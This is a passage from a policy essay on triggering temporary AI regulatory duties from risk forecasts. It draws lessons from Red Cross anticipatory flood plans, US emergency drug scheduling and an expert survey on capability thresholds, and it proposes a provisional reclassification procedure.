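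The team had about six years of daily river forecasts and measurements, but could not be certain that at most half of its actions would prove unnecessary in the long run. If staff acted whenever the forecast chance of a flood reached 30%, there was a 24% chance of exceeding that limit. Raising the trigger to 70% lowered that chance only to 18%. In November 2015 a forecast set off the plan for the first time, and one of the project areas later reported flooding.

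The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) introduced a newer scheme of simplified plans in 2022 and had approved 21 by June 2025. According to IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025), forecasts had triggered five of them, but the expected hazard arrived in only three cases. In two of those three, help began much closer to the event than planned, which meant missed chances to protect people. With only five cases, the long-run share of false alarms could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A budget limit of about 220,000 Swiss francs per plan kept the mistakes fairly cheap, though the review also stresses the need to keep people's trust after a false alarm.

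The plans take effect quickly because most of the slow work is done beforehand. Most plans took six to 12 months to write, and approval took an average of 205 days after submission. Setting the trigger and studying the effects of past disasters were the hardest parts. An AI regulator should expect similar delays when it first sets up a trigger, even if it can act within days afterwards.

One way of judging flood preparations in Uganda would transfer well to AI. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues count an action as successful if the flood comes at any time while the action still offers protection. Drainage trenches offer protection for about 90 days. Stricter duties that lasted a year could similarly be useful even if a capability arrived several months later than forecast, and the dates in AI forecasts have often been wrong by at least that much.

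Aid workers also use judgement when a forecast is close to the trigger for action. Anticipation Hub reports that aid workers in Mozambique consulted meteorologists and then began helping people before a cyclone, although the forecast winds were slightly too weak to meet the trigger. IFRC recommends making clear who may take such a decision and on what evidence. An AI regulator with this freedom could act on a model that a company had kept just below a threshold, but the company would find it harder to predict its duties.

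Floods are much easier to plan for than AI disasters because they recur in the same places and forecasters can check their predictions every season. AI companies could also change their behaviour to avoid a trigger, a problem that flood planners don't have with rivers. Few households object to receiving purification tablets they turn out not to need, but a company may go to court if it has to delay a product because of a false alarm.

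### Temporary controls on new drugs

US drug law is a closer legal precedent, because it imposes strict controls on people who may not want them. In 1984 Congress added a faster procedure for dangerous new drugs, according to a Department of Justice brief. The procedure lets the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) put a substance in Schedule I, the strictest category, without completing the usual process.

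The U.S. Code's *Authority and criteria for classification of substances* lets the government temporarily schedule a substance if it finds this necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", publishes its reasons, notifies the health department and waits at least 30 days. The order expires after two years. The government can extend it by up to one year, but only while it is working on a permanent rule, and must cancel it when that work ends. For example, the DEA temporarily placed a synthetic drug called CUMYL-PEGACLONE in Schedule I on 12 December 2023. The order took effect that day and would have expired two years later without an extension.

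These orders rely mainly on harm that is already visible. The government must consider the pattern and extent of abuse, the risk to public health, and evidence such as smuggling or secret manufacture. The same part of the U.S. Code has a more preventive rule for anabolic steroids. The government can temporarily control a new substance that meets the scientific criteria for a steroid if this would help prevent misuse, without having to show an imminent hazard. This is closer to acting on a forecast, because the government infers the danger from the substance's similarity to known drugs.

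Chemists can avoid a ban on a named substance by making a slightly different one. In April 2022 the DEA put seven synthetic opioids from one chemical family in Schedule I, and DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2024) added two more from the same family in July 2024. For variants of fentanyl, the agency instead defined the whole class by five possible changes to the molecule. The Federal Register (2024) names seven substances that already met this definition. An AI law could similarly extend a temporary order to every model derived from the one that caused concern, so that a company could not avoid the order by releasing a modified version.

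The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fast procedure in 1991 in *Touby v. United States*. The law bars courts from reviewing a temporary order directly, but the Court reasoned that this only postpones a challenge until the permanent rule is issued. Anyone charged under a temporary order can also contest it as part of their defence.

A laboratory can usually tell whether a sample contains a banned chemical, but testers may disagree about what an AI model can do. The controls on fentanyl variants disrupted few lawful users because the variants had no approved medical use, whereas a leading AI model may already have millions of lawful users when controls take effect. Temporary controls would therefore do less damage if a regulator applied them before release, but that is also when the regulator knows least about the model.

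### Which responses experts support

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues also asked their experts what companies should do when a model exceeds different kinds of threshold. The averages below use the same scale as before, from −2 to 2.

| Condition | Response | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Model exceeds a compute threshold | Assess its risks further | 0.97 |
| Model exceeds a capability threshold | Notify an independent public body | 1.16 |
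| Model exceeds a capability threshold | Add safeguards | 1.23 |
| Model exceeds a capability threshold and adequate safeguards are not possible | Pause development and deployment | 0.83 |
| Model crosses a red line | Pause development and deployment | 1.27 |

The strong support for a pause at a red line is less striking given that red lines in the survey meant abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. On the more general question of whether capability thresholds should help decide on a pause, the average response was only 0.50, and the experts disagreed more than on almost any other question.

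On average, they were neutral (0.00) about whether risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule such as "a model above this level of risk may not be released". Abaluck's automatic pause would be such a rule. They strongly favoured checking thresholds before release (1.46) but only mildly favoured checking them before training (0.46), when a forecast could give the most warning.

Companies might resist even light duties. Surveyed experts outside the private sector supported using compute to choose models for closer scrutiny (0.79), while private-sector experts leaned slightly against it (−0.17). Among other limitations, the survey did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and its results predate much of the progress described earlier.

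The experts' answers match the choices of aid managers in Uganda, who accepted frequent false alarms for cheap measures but not for evacuation. A regulator could adopt the first part of Abaluck's system fairly soon, with inside access, regular forecasts and an audit whenever the risk passed a low threshold. An automatic pause should require stronger evidence, such as agreement between several evaluators with good track records, supported by test results.

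This caution has a drawback, because the cost-loss rule can justify a pause at a low probability when the possible harm is very large. But nobody has shown that forecasts of AI disasters are well enough calibrated to use the rule this way. A pause of a few weeks while people examine the evidence would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the company had to stop only the work that caused the warning.

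### Provisional reclassification

Legislators could combine these ideas in a procedure for temporary reclassification. The law would list the permitted grounds, such as a forecast above a set level or a model's partial success in a simulated attack. The regulator would give 30 days' notice, during which the company could respond. The stricter duties would then apply for a year, with one extension of six months if the regulator was already working on a permanent decision. They would end sooner if the company showed that the forecast relied on a mistake, that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous, or that its safeguards were good enough.

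EU law already lets providers contest the compute presumption, but legislators would have to amend the AI Act to allow a temporary designation based on a forecast.

Businesses could object that they cannot plan around a probability that changes every week. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by checking forecasts on fixed dates and publishing the duties in advance. Companies would then know which duties they might face and for how long, though not when those duties would begin. The right to respond also conflicts with Abaluck's sealed explanations, since a company would struggle to contest a forecast without seeing the reasons for it. The regulator could show each company the reasoning about its own models and remove anything that came from competitors.

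Another objection is that legislators would be delegating too much power, possibly to a computer program. The *Touby* decision suggests that US courts may accept a temporary power if the law sets clear conditions and people can challenge the result later. But *Touby* concerned decisions by officials, so it does not settle whether an AI forecast could impose duties automatically, and it has no authority in the EU. An official should therefore make the decision and give reasons, as in Mehta's system. To prevent delay, the law could make the duties start automatically unless the official published reasons against them within two weeks.

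Companies would also look for ways around the procedure. A company could use a 30-day notice period to release its model before the duties began, so the duties should cover anything released during that period. Mehta warns that companies may race towards a milestone or hide their progress if they expect stricter rules once they reach it, and recommends increasing duties in gradual steps instead of one large jump. Regulators could misuse the procedure too, by repeatedly renewing temporary measures. The US drug law limits this by allowing only one extension, and only while permanent proceedings are under way.

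The regulator would need enough skilled staff to judge companies' responses. If each case took three specialists two months, to use invented numbers, ten cases a year would keep five specialists fully occupied, and 40 would need 20. AI evaluators would make warnings easier to produce, but people would still have to carry out the audits, so a low threshold could create more work than the regulator could handle. Duties might then expire because nobody had finished examining the model, even though the danger remained. To avoid this, the law could let reporting and testing duties continue until the regulator reached a decision. A pause would still end on its expiry date unless the regulator had found enough evidence to extend it.
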